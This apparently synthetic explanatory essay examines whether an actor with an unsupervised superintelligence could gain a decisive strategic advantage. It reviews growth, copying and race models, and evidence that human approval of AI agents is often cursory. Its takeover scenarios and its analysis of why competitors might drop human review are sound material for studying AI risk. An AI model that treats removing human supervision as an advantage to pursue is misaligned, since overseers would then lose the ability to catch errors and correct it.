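# Wide access to powerful AI and the risk that one actor with an unsupervised superintelligence gains a decisive advantage

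## The argument and the terms it uses

A superintelligence is an AI system far better than the best people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Several writers argue that the first actor to let such a system work without human supervision could gain a lead so large that no rival could stop it. That actor might be a government, a company, a small group or one person. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this lead a "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and that is now its usual name. The term is also used well outside philosophy. A commentator for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, wrote in January 2026 that learning the term had helped make sense of Silicon Valley's views on AI.

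If one actor could gain a decisive advantage through AI, then who may use the strongest AI is a question of security. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), want many parties, within and across countries, to keep access so that power does not concentrate. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn that the spread of AI systems skilled at hacking or virology would make it easier for rogue actors to cause a catastrophe. Both worries can be right, and how much each should count depends partly on whether the argument for a decisive advantage holds.

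Govind Pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, traces the argument to the statistician I. J. Good, who noted in 1965 that a machine cleverer than people would also be better than people at designing machines, so each generation could build a cleverer one. This feedback is called an intelligence explosion. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the modern version of the argument the "dominance doctrine" and contrasts it with two others. Believers in the extinction doctrine expect a superintelligence to escape everyone's control, so that no human actor keeps the advantage. Believers in the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over much human work without any one actor prevailing over the rest.

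### What makes an advantage decisive

In 2014, Bostrom defined a decisive advantage as a level of technological and other advantages great enough for the holder "to achieve complete world domination". This is a higher threshold than an ordinary lead, which means more money, better weapons or better odds in a war. Being "merely much more powerful" is not enough. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, points to Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States was stronger than its opponents by every measure but, in Mateusz's judgement, failed to get the political outcome it fought for.

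By this definition, the holder of a decisive advantage can stop others from catching up, unlike the holder of an ordinary lead. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) had already described a possible outcome, a world order in which a single decision-making agency at the top can prevent any threat to its own supremacy. Bostrom called this a singleton and thought it might last for ever, given good enough surveillance and similar technology.

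"World domination" is hard to test for, so Pimpale defines a decisive advantage as the ability of one actor, alone, to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology than its own while it continues developing. Pimpale also requires that the actor plausibly have the political will to do this. On this test, a pathogen that would kill 99 per cent of humanity and spare a few immune people gives a decisive advantage to a terrorist group that might release it, but not to a democracy, which would not. Bostrom kept ability and willingness separate, which seems better for judging risk, since a later government or a new chief executive may have the will that the present one lacks.

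Domination also differs from destruction. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, a short reference entry, describes domination as possibly much harder to achieve, because whoever holds the advantage may have to be safe from every existing and future attack. A group able to kill millions of people may be unable to rule anyone. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* covers a narrower case, an economic lead that reinforces itself until the follower cannot restore the balance.

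### Five premises

Writers rarely set the argument out in full. It needs five premises:

1. A superintelligence outperforms people at research, strategy, hacking and production.
2. Removing human supervision makes it faster.
3. The gain compounds, because the AI also improves AI.
4. The holder can convert the lead into economic, military or political power.
5. Rivals cannot copy the technology, defend themselves or intervene in time.

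The conclusion depends on all five premises being true. Someone who gives each premise an 80 per cent chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, should give the conclusion about a 33 per cent chance (0.8⁵). At 95 per cent each, the figure rises to about 77 per cent. AI could still be dangerous if the argument fails. As Mateusz observes, a system might be able to destabilise civilisation without being able to reliably deliver victory to one side.

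The rest of the argument depends on the first premise, because without it an unsupervised AI has no edge. Bostrom set a very high bar for that premise. He listed six "superpowers" an AI might have: amplifying its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and economic productivity. According to the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 8*, he counted an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeded the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation. Benchmarks and contests supply a much easier test, such as beating the best human expert. The same notes quote the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who doubted that a large gain in intelligence must bring a large gain in power. He argued that most of the growth in brain size came before humans appeared and had no such effect. Evolution is a loose guide here, because researchers can test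 an AI's hacking or research directly, though strategy on the scale of states is harder to test.

The second premise rests on the idea that people slow machines down. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the speed of human brains and the schedules of institutions to keep limiting good decisions, even with superintelligent advisers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) includes a small measurement from today's systems. Claude Code is the company's programming agent, an AI that takes actions as well as answering questions, and its "auto mode" replaces a person's approval of each action with an automated check. Among business customers who adopted it, users of auto mode submitted about 25 per cent more proposed code changes. Those users chose the mode, so some of the difference may reflect who they are, and 25 per cent is far from a decisive lead. Records of AI working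 with and without human approval are the best evidence on how much supervision slows it down. If supervision turns out to take little time, or to catch errors that would waste more time than it takes, a supervised leader might still win, but dropping supervision would gain it nothing.

In Amadori and colleagues' account of the third premise, the skill of human researchers no longer limits progress once AI does most or all of AI research. The actor with the best AI then makes the fastest progress, and a small lead becomes a large one. This requires the leader to improve at a *faster rate* than the follower, because if both improve twenty-fold in a year, the ratio between them stays the same. The starting size matters too. In the discussion under KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), Paul Christiano calculated that a team with a billion-dollar budget could become 10,000 times as productive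 and still account for only a modest fraction of world output. At 1,000 times, it would remain smaller than the world's militaries. A superpower starts from a far larger base, so it needs a smaller multiple. AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* addresses a related objection, that one project would need more power to innovate than the rest of the world combined. Growth models and company records of AI research bear most directly on these questions, including whether a lead would compound at all.

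The fourth premise is that the leader can turn better AI into power over other people. Without that, the leader would be very good at research but would still have to bargain with everyone else. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, predicted in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024) that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons. Amadori and colleagues list the routes such writers have in mind, including cyberattacks that disable a rival's ability to retaliate, defences against nuclear missiles, huge drone swarms and very rapid growth in industrial output. Pimpale reports the usual doubts: a new weapon may need energy, physical experiments and time as well as intelligence, and armed forces may struggle to fit it into what they already have. It may also fail when first used in the field. The evidence on this premise is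 mostly indirect, and comes from the history of earlier technological leads and from analysis of what particular attacks require.

The fifth premise fails if rivals can copy the leader, defend themselves or intervene. According to a commentary in Lawfare, knowledge leaks, so a leader who speeds up often helps the others catch up faster. On defence, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces in ways that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to intervene against any bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage. But Rendall and colleagues are unsure that cyberattacks would work, and they find it hard to imagine a nuclear power bombing another's data centres over seemingly harmless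 research.

This premise depends heavily on the words "in time". A copy that arrives six months late protects the follower if the leader needs five years to turn its AI into power, but not if the leader needs three months. Evidence on the premise comes from measurements of how far other models trail the strongest, from scenarios that pit weaker defenders against a stronger attacker, and from what governments and companies have done.

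### Degrees of autonomy

"Unsupervised" covers a range, which engineers have graded since at least Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remote-controlled undersea work. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) places that scale at the start of a long line of similar scales. The most useful recent one, from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), has five levels, each named after what is left for the user to do. The paper illustrates them with an agent that has to report on the economic impact of generative AI.

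| The user's role | How the work goes |
|---|---|
| Operator | The user plans the research; the agent suggests searches and carries out an action only when the user asks or approves |
| Collaborator | The two share the plan and the tasks, and the user can take over at any point |
| Consultant | The agent plans and leads, and asks for the user's knowledge and preferences |
| Approver | The agent turns to the user only when stuck, or for sign-off on consequential steps |
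| Observer | The agent does everything; the user can read its logs and press an emergency off-switch |

Full autonomy, as the argument uses the term, covers the bottom row of the table and cases slightly beyond it. An AI is fully autonomous when no person approves its actions or could review them in time to intervene. An off-switch provides real supervision only while someone can tell from the logs when to press it. If an agent acts much faster than people read, the observer can't tell in time.

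Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a choice separate from capability. An owner can require a very capable agent to ask before every step, or let a weak one run unsupervised. AI Frontiers' *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity* merges the two by suggesting that AGI, the usual abbreviation for artificial general intelligence, be read as "autonomous general intelligence" that works completely unsupervised. Keeping them separate is better here because the first premise is about what an AI can do and the second is about what its owner permits.

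The formal level of supervision can also mislead. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved 97 per cent of requests. In a controlled study, a research vendor working for the company slipped one plainly dangerous command into the sessions of 1,053 paid testers. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers caught it, and the rate was about 5 per cent among those who had already clicked through 50 or more prompts. The automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Anthropic was testing its own product, on programming tasks, but it is hard to call what the testers did close supervision. Experienced users seem to supervise by watching rather than by approving each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let Claude Code run with no manual approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, and long-standing users in over 40 per cent. The long-standing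 users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns against 5 per cent for new users.

*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such scales, lists fully autonomous agents as not yet in operation. Auto mode is closest to the approver's level, with a machine making most of the approver's decisions.

### What "access" can mean

People who argue about access to AI often mean different things by "access". The most common kind is use through a service, where the provider runs the model on its own computers and sets the terms. The provider can change those terms or cut a customer off. Anthropic, for example, made auto mode the default for some customers and left it optional for others.

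Whoever has a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run the model and alter it without asking anyone. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download. A thief can obtain the weights of a closed model.

Computing power determines how many copies of a model an actor can run, and how fast. In an invented example, a company and a small research group hold the same weights, but the company can run 200,000 copies at once and the group can run 20. A research project that needs 200,000 days of one copy's work, and can be divided evenly among copies, would take the company one day and the group 10,000 days, or about 27 years. Waiting would not help the group catch up. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated in 2025 that the hardware available for running AI was growing about 2.5-fold a year, while the cost of running a model of given ability was falling about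 ten-fold. Together, these trends allow 25 times as many copies each year. If the group benefits fully from falling costs but buys no hardware, it can run 200 copies after a year. If the company keeps pace with both trends, it can run five million, and its lead grows from 10,000-fold to 25,000-fold.

Finally, an actor may have access to models that nobody outside the developer can use. Amadori and colleagues mention an undisclosed OpenAI model that came second in the finals of a world programming contest. Such models are part of the frontier, meaning the strongest AI in existence at a given time, so the public can have every released system and still be behind the frontier.

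### One holder, a few, or very many

Three ways of distributing the strongest AI recur in the literature. In the first, a single government, company or person controls it, and in the second, a handful of states or companies do. Both are forms of exclusive access. The third is wide access, in which very many independent actors can use AI at or near the frontier, whatever else they lack.

A single holder of powerful AI may abuse its position or make a terrible mistake, with nobody outside able to correct it; in Bostrom's words, "all the eggs are in one basket". If a few actors hold it, each may race for fear of the others, and Rendall and colleagues see three ways this could end badly: a rival wins, a war breaks out, or humans lose control of the AI altogether. If very many hold it, some may use it to cause a catastrophe, a risk that Hendrycks and colleagues associate with rogue actors. The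 Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* describes open-weight models as helping to prevent a concentration of power but needing strong defences against misuse.

A single model can fall under all three headings, depending on the kind of access. Millions of people may use it through a service, while only a few companies own enough hardware to run many copies of it, and its developer may be the only one with its successor.

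## Growth models: when a lead widens and when rivals catch up

When two economies grow exponentially at the same rate, say 3 per cent a year, the ratio between them stays the same. Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the Ethereum blockchain, applied this point to AI in a 2024 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. He argued that if the growth rate itself rises, anyone slightly ahead gets further ahead. His worst case was a single leap, such as the discovery of nanotechnology, after which the discoverer would make all the following discoveries before anyone else.

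The argument's third premise, that a lead compounds, therefore holds only if growth speeds up or some other feedback favours the leader. Rivals must also copy slowly enough that the lead still widens.

### Growth that speeds up

The simplest growth of this kind is hyperbolic. Tom Davidson uses it in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an analysis that he describes as speculative:

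Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is an economy's starting size, t is time, and k sets how strongly size raises the growth rate. An economy twice as large grows at twice the percentage rate. In this example, k = 0.1, the leader starts at 1.1, the follower starts at 1.0, and they neither trade with nor copy each other.

| Time | Leader's size | Follower's size | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.10 |
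| 5 | 2.44 | 2.00 | 1.22 |
| 8 | 9.17 | 5.00 | 1.83 |
| 9 | 110 | 10 | 11 |

At t = 5 the leader is only 22 per cent larger than the follower, which would give an observer little reason for alarm. At t = 9 it is 11 times as large. In the equation, the leader's size becomes infinite at about t = 9.1 and the follower's at t = 10. No real economy can grow to infinite size, so the equation can only describe a period of growth that ends when energy, materials or ideas run short.

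The follower always reaches each size 0.91 units of time after the leader, but the ratio between their sizes grows because more and more growth fits into that delay. In Davidson's example, a country whose economy is 50 per cent larger than its rival's is about 14 years ahead when both grow at 3 per cent a year. If both later speed up until output doubles every two years, 14 years amounts to seven doublings, and the leader is 128 times as large. But if growth then stops, the follower reaches the same level 14 years later, so the leader has to use its lead before then.

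Davidson expects growth to speed up because AI that can do both mental and physical work would let a country turn output into more labour, which would produce more output to turn into labour again. He acknowledges that most economists expect no great acceleration. If they are right, the ratio would hardly change, and the case for one country outgrowing the others would need a different argument.

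### Months ahead and ideas ahead

In a 2019 essay on "soft takeoff", Daniel Kokotajlo argued that even gradual progress could produce a decisive lead. The essay starts from a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, with many projects sharing in the progress. Kokotajlo claims that at any time since the Industrial Revolution began, a country 30 years ahead of everyone else in military technology could have beaten the rest of the world combined. At 10 to 100 times the speed, the equivalent lead is between about four months and three years, which is fairly common among technology companies.

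Kokotajlo uses a toy model to answer the common objection that no single project could innovate faster than all the others combined. In the model, every project can use all published ideas plus its own secret ones, so the project with the most secret ideas is ahead, even if the others together discover far more. Spies and leaks would erode that lead, but Kokotajlo expected them to spread secrets at roughly the current speed, because people and institutions would not become 10 times faster when research did.

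Kokotajlo later found that this argument had mistakenly treated a lead in ideas and a lead in time as the same thing. Suppose a leader has 90 secret ideas and the follower discovers 30 a year, which puts the follower three years behind. If everyone's research becomes 10 times faster, the follower needs less than four months to find 90 ideas. To stay three years ahead, the leader would have to build up 900 secret ideas. That is hard if most of its progress comes from published work that its rivals can also use. Kokotajlo still thought that a company doing about 30 per cent of the strategically important research at the start could manage it.

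The corrected argument fits the hyperbolic example, where the lead in time stayed fixed because each economy grew entirely by its own efforts. The more the two economies share, the more the lead shrinks in months as progress speeds up. A general acceleration therefore favours the leader only to the extent that the leader's progress is private.

### Could one country outgrow the rest?

Davidson applies the hyperbolic argument to whole countries. A country that outgrew all others could gain a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone. He sets aside whether other countries would use force to prevent this, and works through four objections.

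First, countries that trade grow as a group, so the size of the trading bloc matters more than the size of any one member. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it cut itself off, the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can pull away alone. Davidson thinks an AI leader might reach that share, because Britain's share rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, from 1 to 8 per cent. If the ratio of American output to everyone else's rose eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3, the United States would produce more than 70 per cent of world output.

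The comparison is weak because Britain took four centuries and finished far short of a majority. Davidson also counts the United States and its allies as a bloc that already has more than half. His figures for the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia add up to 50.5 per cent, so the bloc would lose its majority if even Australia left.

Even a country with a majority of world output depends on others for essential goods. Advanced chips, for example, require machines from ASML, a Dutch company, and no country controls the whole supply chain. Davidson replies that a sudden break in trade might cut everyone's output to a third, leaving the leader's share unchanged. If output soon doubles every year or faster, the loss would not last long, and the threat of a break might win the leader favourable terms. This depends on everyone losing the same proportion of output.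 If the leader has 60 units of output and the rest have 40, and the break cuts the leader's output to a sixth and the others' to a third, the leader ends up with 10 units against 13.3. It loses its majority, and with it the growth advantage that was supposed to make up for the damage from the break.

Davidson finds the third objection, copying, the most convincing. Countries behind the frontier can imitate what the leaders had to discover, which is how Japan and China grew so quickly in the twentieth century. AI has been easy to copy so far. Davidson notes that a performance graph published when OpenAI announced its o1 model made similar systems much easier to build. Customers who buy access to a model can train their own on its outputs, and anyone who buys a robot can take it apart.

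Ordinary business would spread the technology too. An American company with a superintelligence would have a huge amount of mental labour to sell, but most of the world's factories and workers are outside America. The quickest profit would come from selling to them, for example by telling German workers how to build better robots in German factories. The robots, and much of the knowledge of how to make them, would then be in Germany. For America to outgrow the rest of the world, its government would have to forbid such sales, which would make American companies poorer in the short run.

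Davidson can imagine two groups making that effort. One is a small faction that has seized power and uses obedient AI to run the government and the economy. The other is an American-led bloc that wants to leave authoritarian countries behind and has begun on a small scale with export controls on AI chips. The same reasoning would apply to a bloc led by China.

His last objection is that forming a bloc sets a precedent. If 51 people out of 100 form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, nothing prevents 26 of the 51 from doing the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this might refuse to form the first bloc. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a national government could prevent its own regions from breaking away. Both replies seem reasonable for a country but less so for an alliance, whose members have their own armies and elections.

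Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only if it made a concerted effort to prevent copying. He doesn't know whether any country would do so, or whether it would work. Even if it did, growth would eventually reach its limits and the others would catch up. He suggests that the leader could make its position permanent by claiming resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country with 90 per cent of world output that claimed 90 per cent of the solar system would keep that share after technology stopped improving.

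### How much copying helps the follower

Davidson gives no figure for the speed of copying. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, puts it into an equation. A follower's monthly progress is the sum of its own research and what it copies, and copying closes a fixed share of the gap:

follower's progress = own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

In Gan's main example δ is about 0.106, so copying closes nearly 11 per cent of the gap each month. The follower starts six months behind, and copying supplies 81 per cent of its progress at first. As the gap narrows, there is less left to copy. If the leader stopped completely, the follower would need 12 months to catch up. By copying alone, it would halve the gap roughly every six and a half months but never quite close it. The follower needs its own research to overtake the leader, and with as much computing power as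 the leader it would catch up in 4.4 months.

These figures show how the parts fit together, but they are not measurements. Gan took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose δ to match. The 81 per cent follows from those choices. Measured lags between real models could replace the six-month figure, though one can't tell from a lag alone how much of the follower's progress came from copying.

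Copying can also speed up everyone. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes a case with three developers, none of which could sustain an intelligence explosion alone. Each one's improvements spread to the others and make their research more productive. As an invented example, suppose there are two developers, and each improvement leads to 0.7 further improvements at the developer that made it and 0.4 at the other. Each developer's progress would fade if it worked alone, because 0.7 is less than 1, but together they produce 1.1 new improvements for every old one, so progress sustains itself.

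If the leader begins with 10 improvements and the follower with none, the next round brings 7 and 4, and the round after that 6.5 and 5.6. The total rises from 10 to 12.1 while the difference falls from 10 to 0.9. An intelligence explosion can therefore happen without anyone pulling ahead. Sharing protects against domination by one actor here, but it also starts an explosion that secrecy would have prevented, which is a drawback for anyone worried about losing control of AI.

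### Could one company do it?

In an appendix, Davidson asks whether a single company could outgrow the world. It would first need a monopoly on the strongest AI, perhaps by automating its research before anyone else and then buying most of the available chips. It would then have to use that monopoly to build factories, robots and power stations before a rival caught up. Davidson puts the world's productive physical capital at about $400 trillion. To exceed that, a company that had acquired $1 trillion of capital and had nine months left would have to double its stock every month, which would bring it to $512 trillion.

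Davidson himself estimated that physical capital would take about a year to double just after human-level AI arrives. At that speed the company would have about $1.7 trillion after nine months and would need more than eight years to reach $400 trillion. In a later note to the appendix, he called the scenario more plausible than he had thought, because the relevant moment comes after AI has finished improving its own software, when its robot designs would be better. He still considers it unlikely. A company can coordinate more easily than a country and can refuse sales that would help its rivals. But it has to operate on some government's territory, and Davidson expects that government to have very strong security reasons to step in.

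### RAND's model of three gaps

A country that leads in size or technology can still use its AI badly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, cites the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who argues that in past technological revolutions power shifted towards the countries that spread a technology through their economies, and that these were not always the countries that invented it. Others reply that superintelligent systems could remove the obstacles to their own use.

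In February 2026 RAND published a model by its economist Tobias Sytsma that compares one leading bloc with one following bloc. The model separately tracks the gaps in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have to run it on.

| Gap | How it changes over time |
|---|---|
| Technology (x) | dx/dt = φ + λ₁x + β·min(z, h) |
| Deployment (z) | dz/dt = ξ + ρx + λ₂z − τ·max(z − h, 0) |
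| Hardware (h) | dh/dt = ψ + μy + λ₃h |

Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio. Zero means that the blocs are level, 0.69 means that the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means 100 times as much. The first term in each equation is a temporary head start, which lasts between three months and two years and then fades. The other terms are feedbacks:

- β is learning from use: wider deployment produces data and experience that improve the technology.
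- ρ is the extra deployment that better technology brings.
- τ slows deployment when it outruns the available hardware.
- μ is the hardware that the leader buys with its extra income (y is the income gap).

Each of the three λ terms measures how the size of a gap affects its own growth. If λ₁ is negative, copying and catch-up shrink the technology gap. If it is positive, better AI helps its owner build still better AI faster than rivals can copy it, which is Sytsma's version of an intelligence explosion. If the leader's technology starts out 1.5 times as good as a rival's and we ignore the other terms, after five years the ratio falls to about 1.2 at λ₁ = −0.14 and rises to about 140 at λ₁ = 0.50, the highest value Sytsma allows.

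With plentiful hardware and capital that adjusts quickly, the gaps close in the long run if two conditions hold:

λ₁ + λ₂ < 0 and λ₁λ₂ > βρ

The second condition compares the forces that shrink the gaps with the loop between technology and deployment. If λ₁ and λ₂ are both −0.2, their product is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.3, the loop's strength is 0.09, which is larger, so the gaps widen even though rivals constantly copy the technology. Sytsma calls this a development flywheel.

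Scarce hardware breaks that loop but makes room for another, in which the leader's income buys hardware, the hardware allows more deployment, and deployment improves the technology. The main condition for the gaps to close then becomes:

λ₁(λ₃ + μ) > βμ

With λ₁ and λ₃ at −0.2 and μ at 0.05, the left side is 0.03, so the gaps widen only if β is above 0.6. A hardware shortage makes divergence harder here but doesn't rule it out, because a rich leader can buy its way past the shortage faster than a poorer follower. Slow investment adds further conditions when hardware is scarce, but only delays the result when hardware is plentiful.

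In this model, whether a lead becomes a decisive economic advantage therefore depends on the feedbacks, not on the lead's size. Even a large lead fades if gaps tend to close, and even a very small one grows if they tend to widen. Sytsma adds that such an advantage gives its holder the resources to dominate, but not necessarily the intention to do so or military control.

### What happened in the 4,000 runs

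Nobody knows the true values of most of these parameters, so Sytsma chose a range for each, drew values at random and ran the model 4,000 times, with each run covering 20 years. About 20 per cent of the runs converged. Between 39 and 62 per cent reached a 100-fold income gap, depending on the length of the head start and the speed of investment. Of the runs that reached it, 96 per cent had a positive λ₁. RAND gives a median time to the 100-fold gap of about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and about 14.5 years without one.

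With a 100-fold gap, a leader that spent a tenth of its income on hardware would be spending 10 times the follower's whole income. But even a gap that large doesn't guarantee domination. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and roughly 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States can't dictate to either because both have nuclear weapons.

The percentages should not be read as probabilities, because they depend on the range Sytsma used for λ₁. He drew it evenly from −0.30 to 0.50. Since 62.5 per cent of that range is above zero, about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs began with the assumption that AI progress reinforces itself, and the conditions for convergence can't hold in any of them. Dividing the runs by the sign of λ₁ is more informative than the overall percentages.

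| | Self-reinforcing progress (λ₁ above zero) | No self-reinforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Runs expected from an even draw | about 2,500 | about 1,500 |
| Runs that reached a 100-fold gap | 1,942 | 82 |
| Share | about 78% | about 5% |

Someone who accepted the rest of the model but gave self-reinforcing progress only a 10 per cent chance would put the chance of a 100-fold gap at about 13 per cent, compared with 51 per cent across all runs, so the disagreement is almost entirely about λ₁.

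The upper limit of 0.50 depends on a guess about how much rivals would copy. Sytsma starts from an estimate that AI software now doubles in efficiency every six months, a logarithmic growth rate of about 1.4 a year. Automated research makes this growth four times as fast, which adds 3 × 1.4. Sytsma assumes that half of software progress matters for the quality of a bloc's technology, and that a quarter of the extra speed survives as a lead after rivals have copied what they can. This gives 0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4, or about 0.53, which Sytsma rounds down. If only a twentieth survived, the limit would be about 0.1, and an even draw from −0.30 to 0.1 would put a quarter of the runs above zero instead of 62.5 per cent. The simulation's result therefore depends heavily on the assumed speed of copying, which Davidson was least sure about. Company records of automated research can help estimate the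 gain in speed, but how much of it rivals would copy has to be estimated separately.

Some of the runs classed as "divergent" were very mild. About 28 per cent of all runs diverged without reaching a 100-fold gap, and in these the leader's income after 20 years averaged only 1.3 times the follower's. Few people would call a 30 per cent lead decisive. The gap would in principle keep widening for ever, but governments, technologies and alliances could change completely within those 20 years.

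Without self-reinforcement, the hardware loop produced 80 of the 82 extreme cases. The development flywheel produced only two, because a shortage of hardware usually limited the growth of deployment.

Sytsma also tested what the follower could do once the leader was five times as rich. One policy, full-stack denial, combines tight controls on advanced chips with limits on the leader's ability to expand its hardware. The success of its strongest version depended heavily on what caused the gap. It prevented the 100-fold gap in 11.5 per cent of the cases with an intelligence explosion and in 92.8 per cent of the others. A milder policy of keeping the leader's AI out of other countries' markets prevented it in 0.8 and 19.3 per cent of these cases, respectively.

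The contrast arises because strong denial lowers λ₁ by only 0.06. If λ₁ started at 0.30, it is still 0.24, and the technology gap continues to reinforce itself. A policy that could cut λ₁ by 0.30 would do much better, but nobody knows whether such a policy exists. The 92.8 per cent figure also comes from only about 80 runs. Sytsma changes the parameters directly, without explaining how a bloc with a fifth of the leader's income would cut off the leader's chips. Such controls are easier to impose for the side that already dominates the supply chain.

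Acting earlier helps in the explosion cases, where strong denial prevented about a quarter of the extreme gaps if the follower began before the leader was far ahead. In the other cases, strong denial worked about equally well from any of the early starting points. Sytsma's general advice to act early rather than wait for certainty therefore matters most when progress reinforces itself, which is also when the follower has the least time to become certain.

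The model's assumption that there are only two blocs matters a good deal. A leader five times as rich as each of four rivals is only 1.25 times as rich as all four together, and by Davidson's reasoning on trade, the rivals could grow as one economy. RAND lists alliances and institutional responses among the model's omissions. Sytsma also assumes that AI can replace human workers perfectly, although a version of the model without that assumption can still produce a decisive advantage.

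Sytsma also leaves out loss of control by assuming that the leader's AI reliably does what the leader wants. This is a large assumption in an argument about AI that works without human supervision, because removing checks may speed up the work but make the AI less obedient. The model has no term for supervision either, so any effect of removing it would have to enter through λ₁, for research, or ρ, for deployment.

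If a leader's model weights leak or the leader publishes them, the technology gap may nearly disappear while the hardware gap stays as it was. Sytsma similarly argues that greater efficiency can close a gap in capability without closing the gap in infrastructure. The example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that appeared to match the best American ones in January 2025 at a fraction of the cost. A leader that still has more computers can use them to build the next model, and reopen the technology gap by keeping that model secret.

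## Race models: why rivals might remove human supervision

An AI that waits for a person to approve its work can go no faster than that person. Suppose an AI research system finishes a step in an hour and a human reviewer needs three hours to check it. A company that reviews every step completes one every four hours, while a rival that has dropped review completes four in that time. If both companies then get AI that works ten times faster, the rival completes a step every six minutes, but the company that reviews still needs more than three hours, making it about 31 times slower. Review therefore puts a company further behind as AI gets faster, even if the reviewers work exactly as before.

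A company can reduce the delay from human supervision by checking only a sample of the AI's steps, or by letting the AI continue during the check, but both methods allow some mistakes to take effect before anyone sees them.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues argue that competition would push people to hand over control to AI, though they don't measure this effect. Firms that refuse to let AI guide their decisions fall behind, so managers give up authority in small steps that each seem sensible. The temptation is greatest in AI research. If fully autonomous research were only ten times faster overall, it would fit a decade of progress into a year. A government that feared a rival's lead might then accept a double-digit chance of losing control of its own AI.

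*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) puts the incentive into a formula:

security = own capability − ψ × rival's capability

The positive number ψ sets how much a rival's strength reduces a country's security. If safety work slows progress, a country that does more of it always loses security, so both countries cut it to the minimum. This follows almost automatically from the formula, which has no term for a disaster. If the formula also includes the harm a disaster would do to the racers, they have a reason to hold back.

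### How the number of racers changes the danger

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the standard model of a race in which precautions slow teams down. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random ability c between 0 and µ and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The model has no separate term for human review, but review fits the definition of s because it lowers risk and takes time.

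A team scores 1 for its own safe success, 0 for a disaster and 1 − e for a rival's safe success, where e is the level of hostility. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If nobody knows any team's ability, including their own, each of n teams has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε then weighs two effects:

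- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth se more to it than a rival's win.
- Its AI becomes riskier by ε, but this matters only if the team wins, so the expected cost is ε/n.

Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which gives

s = µ/(en), and a disaster risk of 1 − µ/(en)

If µ is at least as large as en, every team chooses complete safety.

With µ = 1 and e = 1, two teams settle at a safety level of s = 0.5, which leaves a 50 per cent risk of disaster. At that point, a team that cut safety by a further 0.01 would gain 0.005 and lose 0.005. If three more teams join, the gain is still 0.005 but the loss falls to 0.002, because each team now has only a one-in-five chance of being the one whose AI fails. All five keep cutting safety until s = 0.2, where the risk is 80 per cent.

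| Teams | Abilities unknown, e = 1 | Abilities unknown, e = 0.5 | Everyone's ability public, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0% | 67% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% | 83% |
| 10 | 90% | 80% | 91% |

When abilities are unknown, the danger depends only on the product of hostility (e) and the number of teams (n). Ten teams with e = 0.2 are as dangerous as two teams with e = 1. Wide access could raise n, because more groups may be able to compete to build the next model if weights and methods spread. It could also lower e, because a team that expects to have a copy of the winner's AI within months has less to fear from losing. The danger grows only if n rises by a larger factor than e falls.

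Most people with access to AI would not count as contenders. Someone who uses a model through a service isn't trying to build its successor, and most people who download open weights lack the hardware to try. A policy that gives a billion people access to a strong model could leave n, the number of contenders, at three or four.

Armstrong and colleagues found one case in which extra teams reduce the danger. If each team knows its own ability but not the others', only weak teams take large risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. With e = 0.5 and µ = 5, the risk falls from 3 per cent with two teams to 1.3 per cent with five. The risk falls only if ability matters much more than cutting corners (a high µ). With µ = 1, it rises from 56 to 72 per cent.

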